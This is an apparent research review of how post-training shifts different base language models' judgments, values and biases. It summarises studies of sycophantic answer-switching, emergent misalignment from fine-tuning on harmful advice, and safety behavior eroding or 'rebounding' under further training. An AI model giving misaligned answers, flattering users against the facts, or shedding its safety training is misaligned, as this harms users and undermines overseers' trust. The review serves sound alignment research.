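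The test was a set of awkward social situations. For example, someone asks how their cake tasted, and the speaker thinks it deserves one star out of five. The language model chooses among eight descriptions, four words and their negations, such as "not amazing". From many such choices, Murthy and colleagues used an established model of polite speech in humans to estimate how much weight the language model gives to three goals: being informative, making the listener feel good, and appearing to have a certain balance of honesty and kindness. They also estimated that balance as a number, φ, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information.

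Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training. Both models gave more weight to information when trained on UltraFeedback than on HH-RLHF, but they did not converge, and Qwen gave it more weight than Llama with every dataset and method tested. With DPO, for example, Qwen's weight on information (φ) rose almost to 1 on both datasets, while Llama stayed more balanced.

The exception was PPO, where φ ended up at about 0.7 in all four combinations. One possible reason is that DPO measures success relative to each model's own starting point, whereas PPO rewarded both models with scores from the same reward model, ArmoRM. ArmoRM is built on Llama and is one of the ten reward models that Christian and colleagues tested. If reward models inherit leanings from their bases, PPO may have passed some of Llama's leanings to Qwen. This is speculative, and the other weights did not converge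 in the same way.

Murthy and colleagues suggest that the base model and its pretraining data may matter more than the dataset or method. Both starting models were already assistants, so the experiment can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of the developers' post-training. They also drew this conclusion by comparing the curves by eye, without testing how much each factor explains. Each model got only one pass of SFT and one of DPO or PPO, so longer training might have brought the two closer. The models may also have started with different weights, so a lasting difference doesn't mean that training had little effect on either one. Size is an unlikely explanation for the difference, because the models have 7 and 8 billion parameters.

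### Unequal gains from the same examples

Studies that give different models the same training and compare how much each changes come closer to testing how strongly the models resist it. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three models on 5,984 example answers about social customs in 67 countries. One kind of question is about what a host in Indonesia should do with a wrapped birthday present, where the expected answer is to set it aside and open it later. The study then tested the models on other situations from the same countries. Two AI judges decided whether each answer fit the local custom.

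Both judges found the smallest gain in Qwen 3.5 27B, but it is unclear whether Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B changes more easily. According to one judge, the share of fitting answers rose by 11.2 percentage points in Llama, 7.7 in Gemma and 2.6 in Qwen. The other judge put the gains at 12.5, 12.2 and 6.4 points. On eight countries absent from the training data, Gemma gained more than Llama, 8.0 points against 6.8, averaged over both judges.

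The starting levels explain some of the remaining difference. Qwen began at 74 percent, so it had less room to improve than Llama, which began at 59 percent. The table's first row shows the shares before and after training, averaged over the judges, with the change in log-odds in parentheses. The log-odds of an average are only a rough guide, because the individual questions have different probabilities.

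| Test and training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country named; plain training | 58.6% → 70.4% (+0.52) | 63.9% → 73.9% (+0.47) | 73.7% → 78.2% (+0.25) |
| False claim about the custom; plain training | 17.3% → 5.7% (−1.24) | 16.8% → 4.0% (−1.58) | 40.8% → 15.3% (−1.34) |
| False claim about the custom; training with corrections | 17.3% → 85.4% (+3.33) | 16.8% → 87.6% (+3.55) | 40.8% → 92.4% (+2.87) |

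On the first test, Llama and Gemma changed by about the same amount in log-odds, and Qwen changed by about half as much, so Qwen's higher starting level doesn't fully explain its smaller change. But the other two rows suggest that Qwen is not generally hard to change. In these tests, the prompt also stated a false custom, for example that people in Indonesia open gifts immediately. Plain training made all three models more likely to follow the false claim, and Qwen shifted about as much as the others. When Arif and colleagues added examples that correct false claims, all three models improved greatly and ended within seven points of each other.

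Qwen probably gained little on the first test because it already knew more of the customs, and training examples about some customs reveal little about the rest. After plain training, all three models stayed below 79 percent. Size could be the underlying reason, since the largest model started highest and gained least, but the three models come from three families, so the effect of size can't be separated from the effect of family. The tokenizer is unlikely to matter much here because the judges read complete answers.

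These differences may also come from earlier assistant training rather than from the base models. Arif and colleagues describe the starting models only as "untuned", but the models could already give usable advice in a chat format, so they had probably been trained as assistants.

### A hundred passages about animals

Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, fine-tuned two pretrained base models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on short passages about animal welfare. They wrote the passages in matched pairs that differ in one feature of style. For instance, one passage calls freeing a trapped animal a "moral duty", and its counterpart calls it a "protocol". For each of ten features, they fine-tuned each base model on 100 passages with the feature and, separately, on the 100 matching passages without it. They repeated this with five random seeds, producing 200 fine-tuned models.

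They tested the models on 50 questions, each with one answer in favor of animal welfare and one that acknowledges the concern but reaches a different conclusion. The preference score is the average log-probability per token of the first answer minus that of the second. The table shows the score after training on passages with a feature minus the score after training on passages without it. It leaves out first-person perspective, which had no significant effect on either model.

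| Feature of the passages | Llama-3.2-1B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident claims | +0.192 | +0.013 |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 |
| Evaluative language | +0.164 | +0.039 |
| Story-like structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Events in the present | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedged claims | −0.142 | −0.095 |

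The five largest effects on Llama were all much smaller on Mistral. Brazilek and Dunn suggest that Mistral, the larger model, has stronger priors, which are harder to shift with so little text. The base models' starting scores don't support this. Both preferred the pro-welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions, but Mistral's average preference score was lower, at 0.594 compared with 0.774 for Llama. If stronger preferences were harder to shift, Llama should have moved less than Mistral.

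Size is a more plausible explanation. Both models were trained at the same learning rate for only about 50 steps, which may have trained the network seven times as large more weakly. The tokenizers could also contribute, because splitting the same answers into more tokens lowers the difference per token. But either cause should shrink all the effects by a similar proportion, and severe harm, events in the present and concrete detail had about the same effect on both models. Whatever weakened the other effects therefore depended on the content of the passages, unless the variation is partly noise from a small experiment.

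Comparing the models only with each other also hides whether training raised or lowered their scores. Training on passages without emotion words lowered Llama's preference score from 0.774 to 0.485, and training on passages with emotion words still lowered it to 0.656. Most of Mistral's fine-tuned versions stayed at or slightly above its starting score. So some of Llama's greater sensitivity was a general loss of its existing preference, which different features of the passages slowed or sped up, rather than a greater ability to learn new values.

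### Harmful advice in three model families

The largest difference between model families comes from research on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on harmful answers about one topic starts giving harmful answers about others. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using three datasets of harmful advice on medicine, extreme sports and finance. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. An AI judge counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

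Every model gave some misaligned answers after training on each dataset. Qwen and Llama behaved similarly, but the Gemma models gave far fewer misaligned answers with all three datasets. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, Qwen-14B reached a misalignment rate of up to 36 percent after one pass through the data, while Gemma-3-12B needed three passes to reach 10 percent.

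Size can't explain this gap, since the two models are almost equally large and the overall trend with size was weak. The tokenizer can't directly affect how the judge scores a finished answer. A difference in starting level is harder to rule out, because harmful answers to ordinary questions are too rare before training for a small sample to measure their rate. Suppose one model gives such answers 1 percent of the time and another 0.1 percent. A shift of 4 nats in log-odds would raise the first to 36 percent and the second to only 5 percent. Before training, both might have looked almost perfectly safe in a test with a few hundred answers. Measuring the log-probability of a fixed set of harmful answers before training would show whether Gemma moved less or started further away.

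The same training settings may also change one model family less than another, because a learning rate that suits Qwen could be too low for Gemma. Testing several learning rates for each family would help separate these explanations.

Another objection, from a commenter on the researchers' post, was that going from bad medical advice to other kinds of bad advice is not a very broad change. This affects how to interpret the misalignment rate, but not the comparison between model families, because they all answered the same questions.

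Models can respond differently to the same training even within one family. In the same work, training on insecure computer code made Qwen-Coder-32B, a version specialized for programming, give misaligned answers 6 percent of the time, but did not have this effect on the standard chat model of the same size. Training that a model receives after its first pretraining can therefore affect how it responds to new training. Because these experiments used chat models, Gemma's lower rates may also come from Google's post-training. Turner and colleagues would need to repeat the training on the pretrained versions of Qwen and Gemma to find out how much of the difference comes from pretraining.

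## Different training on the same base model

Two assistants built from the same base model can reach different judgments if they had different kinds of post-training. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that a base model determines what its assistant will conclude. The base model can still matter, because post-training often keeps the base model's information about a case and changes which answer that information favors.

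### Two recipes for one Llama

AlDahoul and Zaki compared training recipes by their effect on the job gap, which is how much less likely a fact-checking model is to rate a claim true when its poster has a lower-status job. The claims come from the fact-checking organization PolitiFact, so each has a correct answer. Each prompt shows a claim with a short profile of its poster, such as a line cook or an accountant. The gap is measured on the z scale, where 0.01 is about 0.4 percentage points when the model's probability of rating a claim true is near 50%.

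Meta and the Allen Institute for AI each trained an assistant from the Llama 3.1 70B base, the Allen Institute using its open Tülu 3 recipe. OLMo-2 32B has a different base and a recipe derived from Tülu 3. The table shows how much each recipe changed the job gap and the *party gap*, which is the extra doubt towards posters who call themselves proud Democrats compared with those who call themselves proud Republicans. A negative change in the party gap means that doubt shifted towards Republicans.

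| Base model | Recipe | Change in job gap | Change in party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | −0.002 | −0.021 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Tülu 3 | +0.021 | −0.064 |
| OLMo-2 32B | Based on Tülu 3 | +0.023 | +0.024 |

The job gap varies with the post-training recipe. It rose with Tülu 3 on both base models, but not with Meta's recipe. Alibaba's and Mistral's recipes produced no rise beyond the change in responses to irrelevant details.

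Both increases are tiny, though, at less than one percentage point. When AlDahoul and Zaki showed OLMo-2 pairs of posters who differed only in their job, it gave different verdicts to about 2 percent of the pairs, both before and after post-training. The base model's split verdicts favored lower-status posters by a net 0.9 percentage points, and the final model's were balanced. The main effect of post-training on the verdicts was therefore to remove a leniency toward lower-status posters, and the new suspicion of them appears only in the probabilities. In October 2026, AlDahoul and Zaki ran the same test on seven commercial Claude, GPT and Gemini models, and none showed greater suspicion of lower-status posters.

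The party gap, by contrast, shifted towards more doubt of Republicans in both models built on Llama and towards more doubt of Democrats in OLMo-2, so the direction of the shift follows the base model. The recipe still affected the size of the shift, since Tülu 3 moved the gap three times as far as Meta's recipe did. AlDahoul and Zaki treat this as a secondary result, and three models could easily line up this way by chance. If this result holds up, a base model can set the direction in which one judgment shifts while leaving another judgment to the recipe.

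The developers probably didn't intend the job gap. AlDahoul and Zaki searched the 866,138 conversations in OLMo-2's SFT data and found no source that paired lower-status jobs with doubting replies. Few conversations attributed a claim to someone with a named job, and most that did were reading-comprehension exercises. The cause is probably spread over many conversations about other things, so a developer would be unlikely to find it by reading the data.

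### Opinions from ordinary instruction data

Training recipes can produce much larger differences on questions of opinion. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on two common SFT datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and ChatGPT, and Alpaca contains synthetic tasks with answers. They then asked the models questions like "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

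On immigration, training the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by 1 point and of a supportive answer by 15. Neither dataset was meant to teach a position on immigration, but these differences match the examples in them. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72 percent of those in WildChat were neutral and 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive.

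Bhatia and colleagues then continued training on standard preference data and concluded that this rarely changes the values set by SFT. "Rarely" may be too strong, because training on UltraFeedback with one method, SimPO, raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 27 points, more than Alpaca's effect on immigration. But most changes were smaller, and the researchers give a plausible reason. In standard preference data, the better and worse answers usually differ in style but take much the same position, so the comparisons contain little information about which position to prefer.

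To check this, the researchers built 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. DPO on these pairs had a large effect. When the supportive answer was preferred, the probability of support for immigration rose by 53 points. When the opposing answer was preferred, the model moved only partway toward opposition, which did not become its main position. This is expected under the additive rule for log-odds, because the model seldom opposed immigration after SFT. PPO hardly moved the model in either direction unless the researchers weakened the KL penalty. The starting point therefore constrained the later stages, but SFT had set that starting point.

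### Countries and policies

Two studies seem to disagree about whether models' political leanings begin in pretraining. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) argue that preferences between countries come from post-training. They gave seven base models and their chat versions short accounts of disputes, such as one in which a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that entered its airspace. The models chose which country acted more justifiably. Bladon and Bent also swapped the two countries and asked which acted less justifiably, so a preference for option A or for the aggressor should largely cancel out.

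Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B changed the most. Its base model was close to neutral, with log-odds of −0.15 for favoring China, while its chat version had log-odds of +2.91, a rise in probability from 46 to 95 percent. The chat version's preference extended to invented countries. It rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and "Bretherland" lowest.

Six of the seven models moved towards China if their maker was Chinese and away from it if their maker was Western, but seven coin flips would come out at least this lopsided one time in eight. Two of the six are also weaker evidence, because Mistral 7B's base model put only 0.04 percent of its probability on the two permitted answers, and GLM 4's base model may already have been trained on instruction data. Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favoring China.

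Even Qwen's result depends on how it answers. When the chat version first wrote a sentence or two of reasoning, its log-odds fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and its final choices split almost evenly between China and the other country. The higher figure comes from immediate answers, so it may be a poor guide to what users read. Bladon and Bent also concede that they can't fully separate the possibility that post-training creates a preference from the possibility that it makes an existing one show up in the test. For Qwen, they lean towards post-training having created the preference, because the base model put over 99 percent of its probability on the permitted answers and still showed no preference.

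Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found more continuity. They classified samples of the training data for three open model families and had the models respond to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as one in favor of free childcare. About 5.4 percent of the pretraining documents leaned left or right, compared with 2.5 percent of the post-training examples, but the post-training data were more one-sided. The pretraining data had about 1.7 to 2.6 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones, while the ratio was 6.3 in Olmo 3's SFT data and 4.5 in its DPO data.

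The Olmo 3 base model leaned in the same direction as the assistant trained from it on the eight policy issues tested, including welfare, migration and the environment, although its leaning was not significant on two of them. Across the eight issues, the base model's positions correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with those in its training documents, and the SFT model's correlated at 0.96 with those in the SFT data. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the match between data and model is largely in place before post-training.

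These correlations can't show which data caused a model's opinions. The four pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model trained on one of them would match the others nearly as well. The Olmo 3 base model was also trained on instruction data during midtraining, so it is poor evidence of what web text alone produces.

The two studies can both be right because they cover different kinds of judgment. Web text contains many opinions on childcare and migration, and in these datasets they lean the same way. It probably contains no similarly consistent opinion on whether the country that owns an unnamed aircraft behaved better than its opponent. If so, a base model would have a leaning on policies that post-training could strengthen, but much less of one on disputes between arbitrary pairs of countries.

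### The job stays visible

A model's verdict can reverse even if the model still encodes the same facts. AlDahoul and Zaki tested OLMo-2 32B at four stages: the base model, after SFT, after DPO, and the final assistant. They used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations. The probe recovered the poster's job with nearly perfect accuracy at every stage. This alone doesn't show that the model uses the job, since the probe recovered the star sign just as well, and a model can carry information that it never uses.

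The researchers therefore tested whether the information affects the answer. They computed a direction for lower status in the same way as the refusal direction and added it to the activations. This shifted the base model's answers towards "true" by 0.010 on the z scale and the final model's answers towards "false" by 0.012. These shifts are close to the job gaps in the models' ordinary answers, −0.009 and +0.014, so this one direction can account for most of the effect.

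In the base model, the status direction pointed partly away from the direction that separates false claims from true ones (cosine −0.24). This opposition disappeared at SFT, the same stage at which the job gap changed sign. Its disappearance explains why the leniency was lost, but not why a slight suspicion replaced it. If the two directions had only become unrelated, a poster's job should have stopped mattering, so something else in the network must also have changed.

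Post-training sometimes changes the information inside the model. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with misleading cues, such as an irrelevant fact or a user's remark that the answer is C. They counted how often a model that had been right without the cue switched to the answer the cue suggested. The Llama 3.1 8B base model switched 11 times and its Instruct version about 5,950 times. In OLMo-2 7B, the share of known questions on which the model switched rose from 5 percent to 58 percent at the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage. Of the five model families, only Qwen 2.5 7B had a base model that switched more often than its assistant, possibly because its pretraining data includes text written by earlier Qwen assistants.

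Gupta and colleagues also found that the activations of the base models other than Qwen carried little information about the cues, and they estimate that post-training amplifies this information three- to fivefold. That estimate is probably too high, because they subtracted what a probe could predict from the question without the cue for the base models, but only chance performance for the assistants. They also applied the probe just before the model answers, when an assistant's activations already reflect whether it will follow the cue, so some of the apparent growth in what the model represents may just reflect its changed answer.

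### Who wrote this text?

Laubrock's November 2026 study most thoroughly separates what a model represents from what it answers. Six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether a human or an AI had written German chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries. A negative d′ here means the answers ranked the texts in the wrong order.

Probes on the models' activations separated the texts well, with a typical d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper passages and 3.70 for the summaries. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did at least as well, so the clues are mostly ordinary differences in vocabulary and style. The models made little use of these clues in their answers. For example, Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −0.36 on the newspaper passages before post-training and −1.01 afterwards.

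Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), but the results were very uneven. When Laubrock tried three versions of the prompt, d′ fell with all three in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type. Labeled examples in the prompt helped both base and post-trained models, but with 16 examples the post-trained model was still less sensitive than its base in all five comparisons. A mistaken idea of AI writing that a few examples could correct therefore doesn't fully explain the decline.

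Post-training also changed how strongly the models responded to a stated share of AI texts. A model that treats this share as a prior probability should raise its log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77 nats, when the share rises from 20 to 80 percent. The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40 nats, and five of the six post-trained models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93. Part of the increase comes from post-trained models giving more extreme log-odds in general. The shift also depends on wording, and naming the human share first cut it from 10.65 to 5.61 nats in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B.

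### Repairing "not"

Post-training can also help a model use information that its base model already has. Laubrock asked the same models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. The table leaves out the two Gemma models, whose base versions seldom answered with "True" or "False". The highest d′ the test can measure is 4.54.

| Model | Probe on base model | Base model's answers | Final model's answers |
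|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

All four base models contained the right answer, but OLMo 2 and Apertus mostly failed to give it. Laubrock trained another probe on plain statements like "The city of Bokaro is in India" and applied it to the negated ones. In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, the probe ranked the negated statements in the wrong order. These two models seem to have failed because they judged whether the city and the country belong together and ignored the "not". SFT corrected the order in both. The order was already correct in the other two base models, and OLMo 3 became somewhat worse after SFT.

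The SFT data may explain why judgments involving negation improved and judgments of authorship didn't. Tülu 3's data, which OLMo 2 used, contain 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false. Laubrock found no requests to judge whether an AI had written a text, either there or in a large sample of Apertus's data. This is only a correlation, and a keyword search can miss requests with unusual wording.

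### Which part of the network changes

Laubrock tested whether post-training changes only the last step before the answer, in which case the final layers should decide the outcome. The test used *model stitching*, which runs the lower layers of one model and passes the result to the upper layers of another. On the textbook summaries, the Apertus base model had a d′ of 0.43 and the SFT version −0.04. A hybrid with the first 8 of its 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT version scored 0.59, and the reverse hybrid scored −0.50. The early layers therefore matter most here. However, both hybrids scored outside the range of the two original models, so stitching also has effects of its own.

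*Activation patching* copies activations from one model into another at chosen words of the prompt. From layer 14 upwards, copying activations at the words of the judged text changed nothing, but copying them at the words after it, which contain the question and the cue to answer, largely transferred the difference between the base model and the SFT version. By the middle of the network, then, the two versions differ mainly in how they use the judged text after processing it.

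In lower layers, representation and readout are less cleanly separated. In Apertus, activations at the judged text carried part of the change in authorship judgments. In OLMo 2, activations at the negated statement carried up to 82 percent of the repair at layer 12, even though all the layers above belonged to the base model. SFT had changed how the model represents the statement, and the base model's upper layers could read the new representation correctly. The job gap and much of the authorship result can fairly be described as a change in readout with the representation left intact, but that description doesn't fit every case.

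### Two thousand labels

Laubrock also trained models to test whether post-training data determines the direction of a judgment. Every version started from the OLMo 2 7B base and was trained on the same 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some versions were also trained on 1,994 judgments about who had written German news articles, labeled either correctly or at random. The table shows the d′ of the models' answers.

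| Texts judged | No authorship examples | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New articles from the same news data | −0.30 | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Newspaper passages | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Training on correct labels made the model good at judging news, fairly good at judging textbook summaries, and worse than chance at judging chats. Results from probes at the words of the texts changed very little, so the training mainly taught the model to use something it already represented.

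The failure on the chats shows how the base model still shaped the result. Laubrock trained a probe to recognize AI-written news from the base model's activations. When applied to the chats, the probe ranked the messages in the wrong order. After training with correct labels, the model's answers to individual chats correlated with the probe's scores at 0.68, compared with 0.04 after training with random labels. A classifier based on word frequencies in the same news articles predicted the answers less well, with a correlation of 0.32. So the labels trained the model to use the base model's representation of AI-written news, which then determined how it judged texts the labels didn't cover.

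The experiment doesn't explain why the official SFT made OLMo 2 worse at judging authorship. The version trained without authorship examples stayed close to the base model, perhaps because its training used only 2 percent of the official conversations and updated a small add-on instead of all the weights.

### Is alignment superficial?

The superficial alignment hypothesis dates from 2023, when Zhou and colleagues found that 1,000 examples could train a base model to follow instructions well. Lin and colleagues then got a base model to follow instructions using only a carefully written prompt. Both results suggested that post-training adds little and mainly teaches a format.

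Lambert accepts that a few examples can change a model a lot but rejects the word "superficial". In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, he describes post-training as extracting and amplifying valuable behaviors in the base model. He compares it to Formula 1, where teams start the season with a new chassis and engine and then gain a lot of speed from aerodynamics. For example, his team raised the average score of the assistant OLMoE from 35 to 48 without redoing most of its pretraining.

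Post-training can make it easier to use skills that a model gained in pretraining. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that strong performance on their tasks first becomes reachable with a pretrained model, but that reaching it can take a program of megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, a far shorter program achieves the same performance.

Laubrock counts the results as partial support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, since models largely keep their representation of a text. Judgments fit the hypothesis less well, because whether a model calls a true statement true is not a matter of format. The elicitation view explains the repaired negations, because the base models held the right answers and training brought them out. It explains OLMo-2's job gap less well. Amplifying the base model's behavior should have made OLMo-2 more lenient towards line cooks, but it became slightly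 suspicious of them. If that suspicion is also said to have been latent in the base model, almost any outcome would count as elicitation.

A small amount of added information can change a model's judgments greatly. For example, a one-line program that swaps "true" and "false" in every answer reverses every verdict.

The base model limits post-training more when it lacks the relevant information. Laubrock also tested statements about a wide range of facts, where the difficulty is knowing the fact. The OLMo 2 base model's answers had a d′ of 1.79, not far below the 2.15 that a probe achieved using its activations. After all of post-training, the d′ of the answers was 1.84.

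## Why some base models shift less than others

Researchers have offered four main explanations for why the same training changes some base models less than others. A model may tend to return to what it learned in pretraining. Long pretraining may alter how strongly a model responds to further training. A model may use the same internal components for different kinds of cases, which makes its judgments on them hard to train separately. Or it may start further from the desired answer. A more distant starting point is the simplest explanation and probably accounts for some of the reported differences. The tendency to return to pretraining is the best-known explanation, but little evidence supports it as a reason base models differ.

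Base models differ in how much value training shifts them, but no 2026 comparison appears to have found one that barely moves. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four base models (Olmo 3 7B and 32B, and Qwen3 8B and 30B-A3B) to follow single values from Anthropic's constitution for its models. Each DPO run used 4,000 preference pairs about one value, and each SFT run used answers to about 5,000 prompts. Training consistently moved the models towards the intended value in test scenarios where two values conflicted.

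### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) that language models are *elastic*, meaning that a post-trained model tends to return to its pretrained behavior during further training. They divide elasticity into *resistance*, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behavior, and *rebound*, its tendency to return to that behavior faster after more extensive post-training. Resistance explains why some base models shift less than others only if some models have more of it.

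The argument depends on viewing a language model as a compressor. A program can use the model's predictions to store text in fewer bits, and a token that the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. This is the training loss in different units, so lowering the loss on a dataset means compressing it better. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it saves the most bits overall by compressing the largest dataset best.

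Ji and colleagues apply this to three datasets: a large one for pretraining, a small one for alignment, and a still smaller one for later training. Let k be the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. Their theorem concerns what happens as the third dataset grows from almost nothing:

rate of change in fit to alignment data ≈ constant × k × rate of change in fit to pretraining data

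For Olmo 3 7B, k is about 130. If the constant is near 1, a little further training would change the model's fit to its post-training data about 130 times as fast as its fit to its pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the stiffer spring, which corresponds to the larger dataset, stretches less.

The theorem's main weakness is that it doesn't account for the order of training. It describes a model that fits all three datasets at once, each in proportion to its size, whereas real post-training comes last and can change the model a lot. Suppose the pretraining data rejected a proposal 95 percent of the time, the post-training data always accepted it, and the question was equally common in both. A model that fit Olmo 3's datasets in proportion to their size would still reject the proposal 94 percent of the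 time. If real models behaved this way, post-training could hardly turn them into assistants.

The proof also assumes that the datasets are independent and that the probabilities in each follow the same heavy-tailed distribution. Ji and colleagues call the assumption about the distribution their main theoretical limitation. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because many pretraining datasets contain replies from assistants.

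The direction of the result is also a problem. Ji and colleagues define their normalized compression rate as a constant minus the code length, so a higher rate means a better fit, although they describe a lower rate as better. In the theorem, the rate for the alignment data rises as the third dataset grows, which by this definition means the model's fit to the alignment data improves. This can happen in the idealized setting because unrelated data evens out the mixture, making it a slightly less bad match for the alignment data. For the pretraining data, the proof drops a term as large as its final answer. Restoring it keeps the factor of k but makes the fit to the pretraining data worsen. The theorem therefore does not establish that further training erodes alignment faster than it erodes pretraining, and the case for elasticity depends on the experiments.

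### Do the experiments show more than forgetting?

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on each of three datasets and saved three checkpoints during training. They then trained earlier checkpoints to imitate the answers of later ones, and the reverse. Training later checkpoints to imitate earlier ones gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. The median difference was 0.016, and the smallest was 0.0002.

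Such consistency is unlikely to be chance, but ordinary learning could produce it without any pull towards pretraining. A later checkpoint has already partly learned the earlier answers through its previous training, while an earlier checkpoint has not been trained on the data that shaped the later answers. The two directions also use different target answers, and some answers are easier than others for any model to predict.

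To test rebound, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive movie reviews and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on a larger number of positive reviews wrote more positive reviews at first but fewer after the negative training. Scores fell steeply and then leveled off. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained models on safe answers and then on unsafe ones, and when they trained them on negative reviews before positive ones.

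The crossover is the best evidence for elasticity, because ordinary forgetting would normally leave a model with more positive training at least as positive as the others. The steep fall and the plateau are weaker evidence, because a model that writes mostly positive reviews gets large gradients from negative examples at first, and these shrink as it adapts. The second round also trains the model to write negative reviews rather than to return to its pretrained behaviour, so its effect is hard to separate from a pull back towards the base model.

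Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give an account of rebound that doesn't require such a pull. They divide the effect of an SFT step into a "driving force" from the training data and a "rebound force" that depends on the model's current answers. For a one-word answer, and ignoring effects between prompts, their equation reduces to

change in p ∝ p(1 − p) × [ (2q − 1) + (1 − 2p) ]

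where p is the model's probability of "yes" and q is the share of "yes" in the training data. The first term in the square brackets is the driving force and the second is the rebound force. Together they equal 2(q − p), which is simply the gap between the data and the model. The rebound force is −0.8 when p is 0.9 and +0.8 when p is 0.1. It is zero at 0.5, wherever the base model started. In this simple case, then, rebound is just part of ordinary gradient descent and contains no memory of pretraining.

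With longer answers, the rebound force also depends on how varied the model's answers are. Huang and colleagues tested this by safety-training Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on responses that ranged from a single fixed template to many styles. Models trained on less varied responses lost their safety behavior faster, even when the later training used ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Each comparison used the same base model, so the amount of pretraining data can't explain the difference.

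All the models had received a short warm-up on Alpaca before the safety training, so training on Alpaca afterwards repeated something they had already learned. Huang and colleagues found that models relearn faster when they return to earlier data, so this repetition could have sped up the reversion. That makes the Alpaca training a weaker test of whether a model reverts without being pushed.

Two of their other results fit poorly with a simple pull towards pretraining. Models fine-tuned on harmful answers returned to normal quickly when trained on benign ones, and they did so however long the harmful training had lasted. Ji and colleagues' account predicts a faster return after longer training. Huang and colleagues describe their results as consistent with their equation, but do not claim to have measured the two forces directly. The equation covers only SFT on limited data.

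*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies elasticity to individual training examples. It attributes more of the reversion to examples with large gradients, which are those where the aligned model's predictions are furthest from the training answers. Ordinary gradient descent would also produce this result.

### Does elasticity grow with size and data?

Elasticity could explain differences between base models, because Ji and colleagues report that it grows with both model size and the amount of pretraining data. In Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' scores fell faster at the start of the negative training and more slowly later. TinyLlama checkpoints trained on more data showed the same pattern, both at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens and, in a separate test, at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 trillion. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also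 showed the effect.

The resistance experiment doesn't show the same trend with size. Averaged over its nine comparisons, the advantage of going backwards was 0.024 for Llama 2 7B and 0.022 for Llama 2 13B. It was 0.032 for Llama 3 8B, which had far more pretraining data but also differs from the Llama 2 models in other ways.

The rebound results also leave unclear what increases with model size and longer pretraining. A model whose score falls faster under new training is easier to change, at least at first. If larger models and those pretrained for longer react more strongly to any fine-tuning, they would reverse faster even without a pull in a particular direction. Research on long pretraining supports this interpretation for the TinyLlama results.

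### Long pretraining

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that more pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning, an effect they call *catastrophic overtraining*. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B on a preference dataset. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Afterward, it was as much as 3 percent worse at following instructions and about 2 percent worse on a set of science questions.

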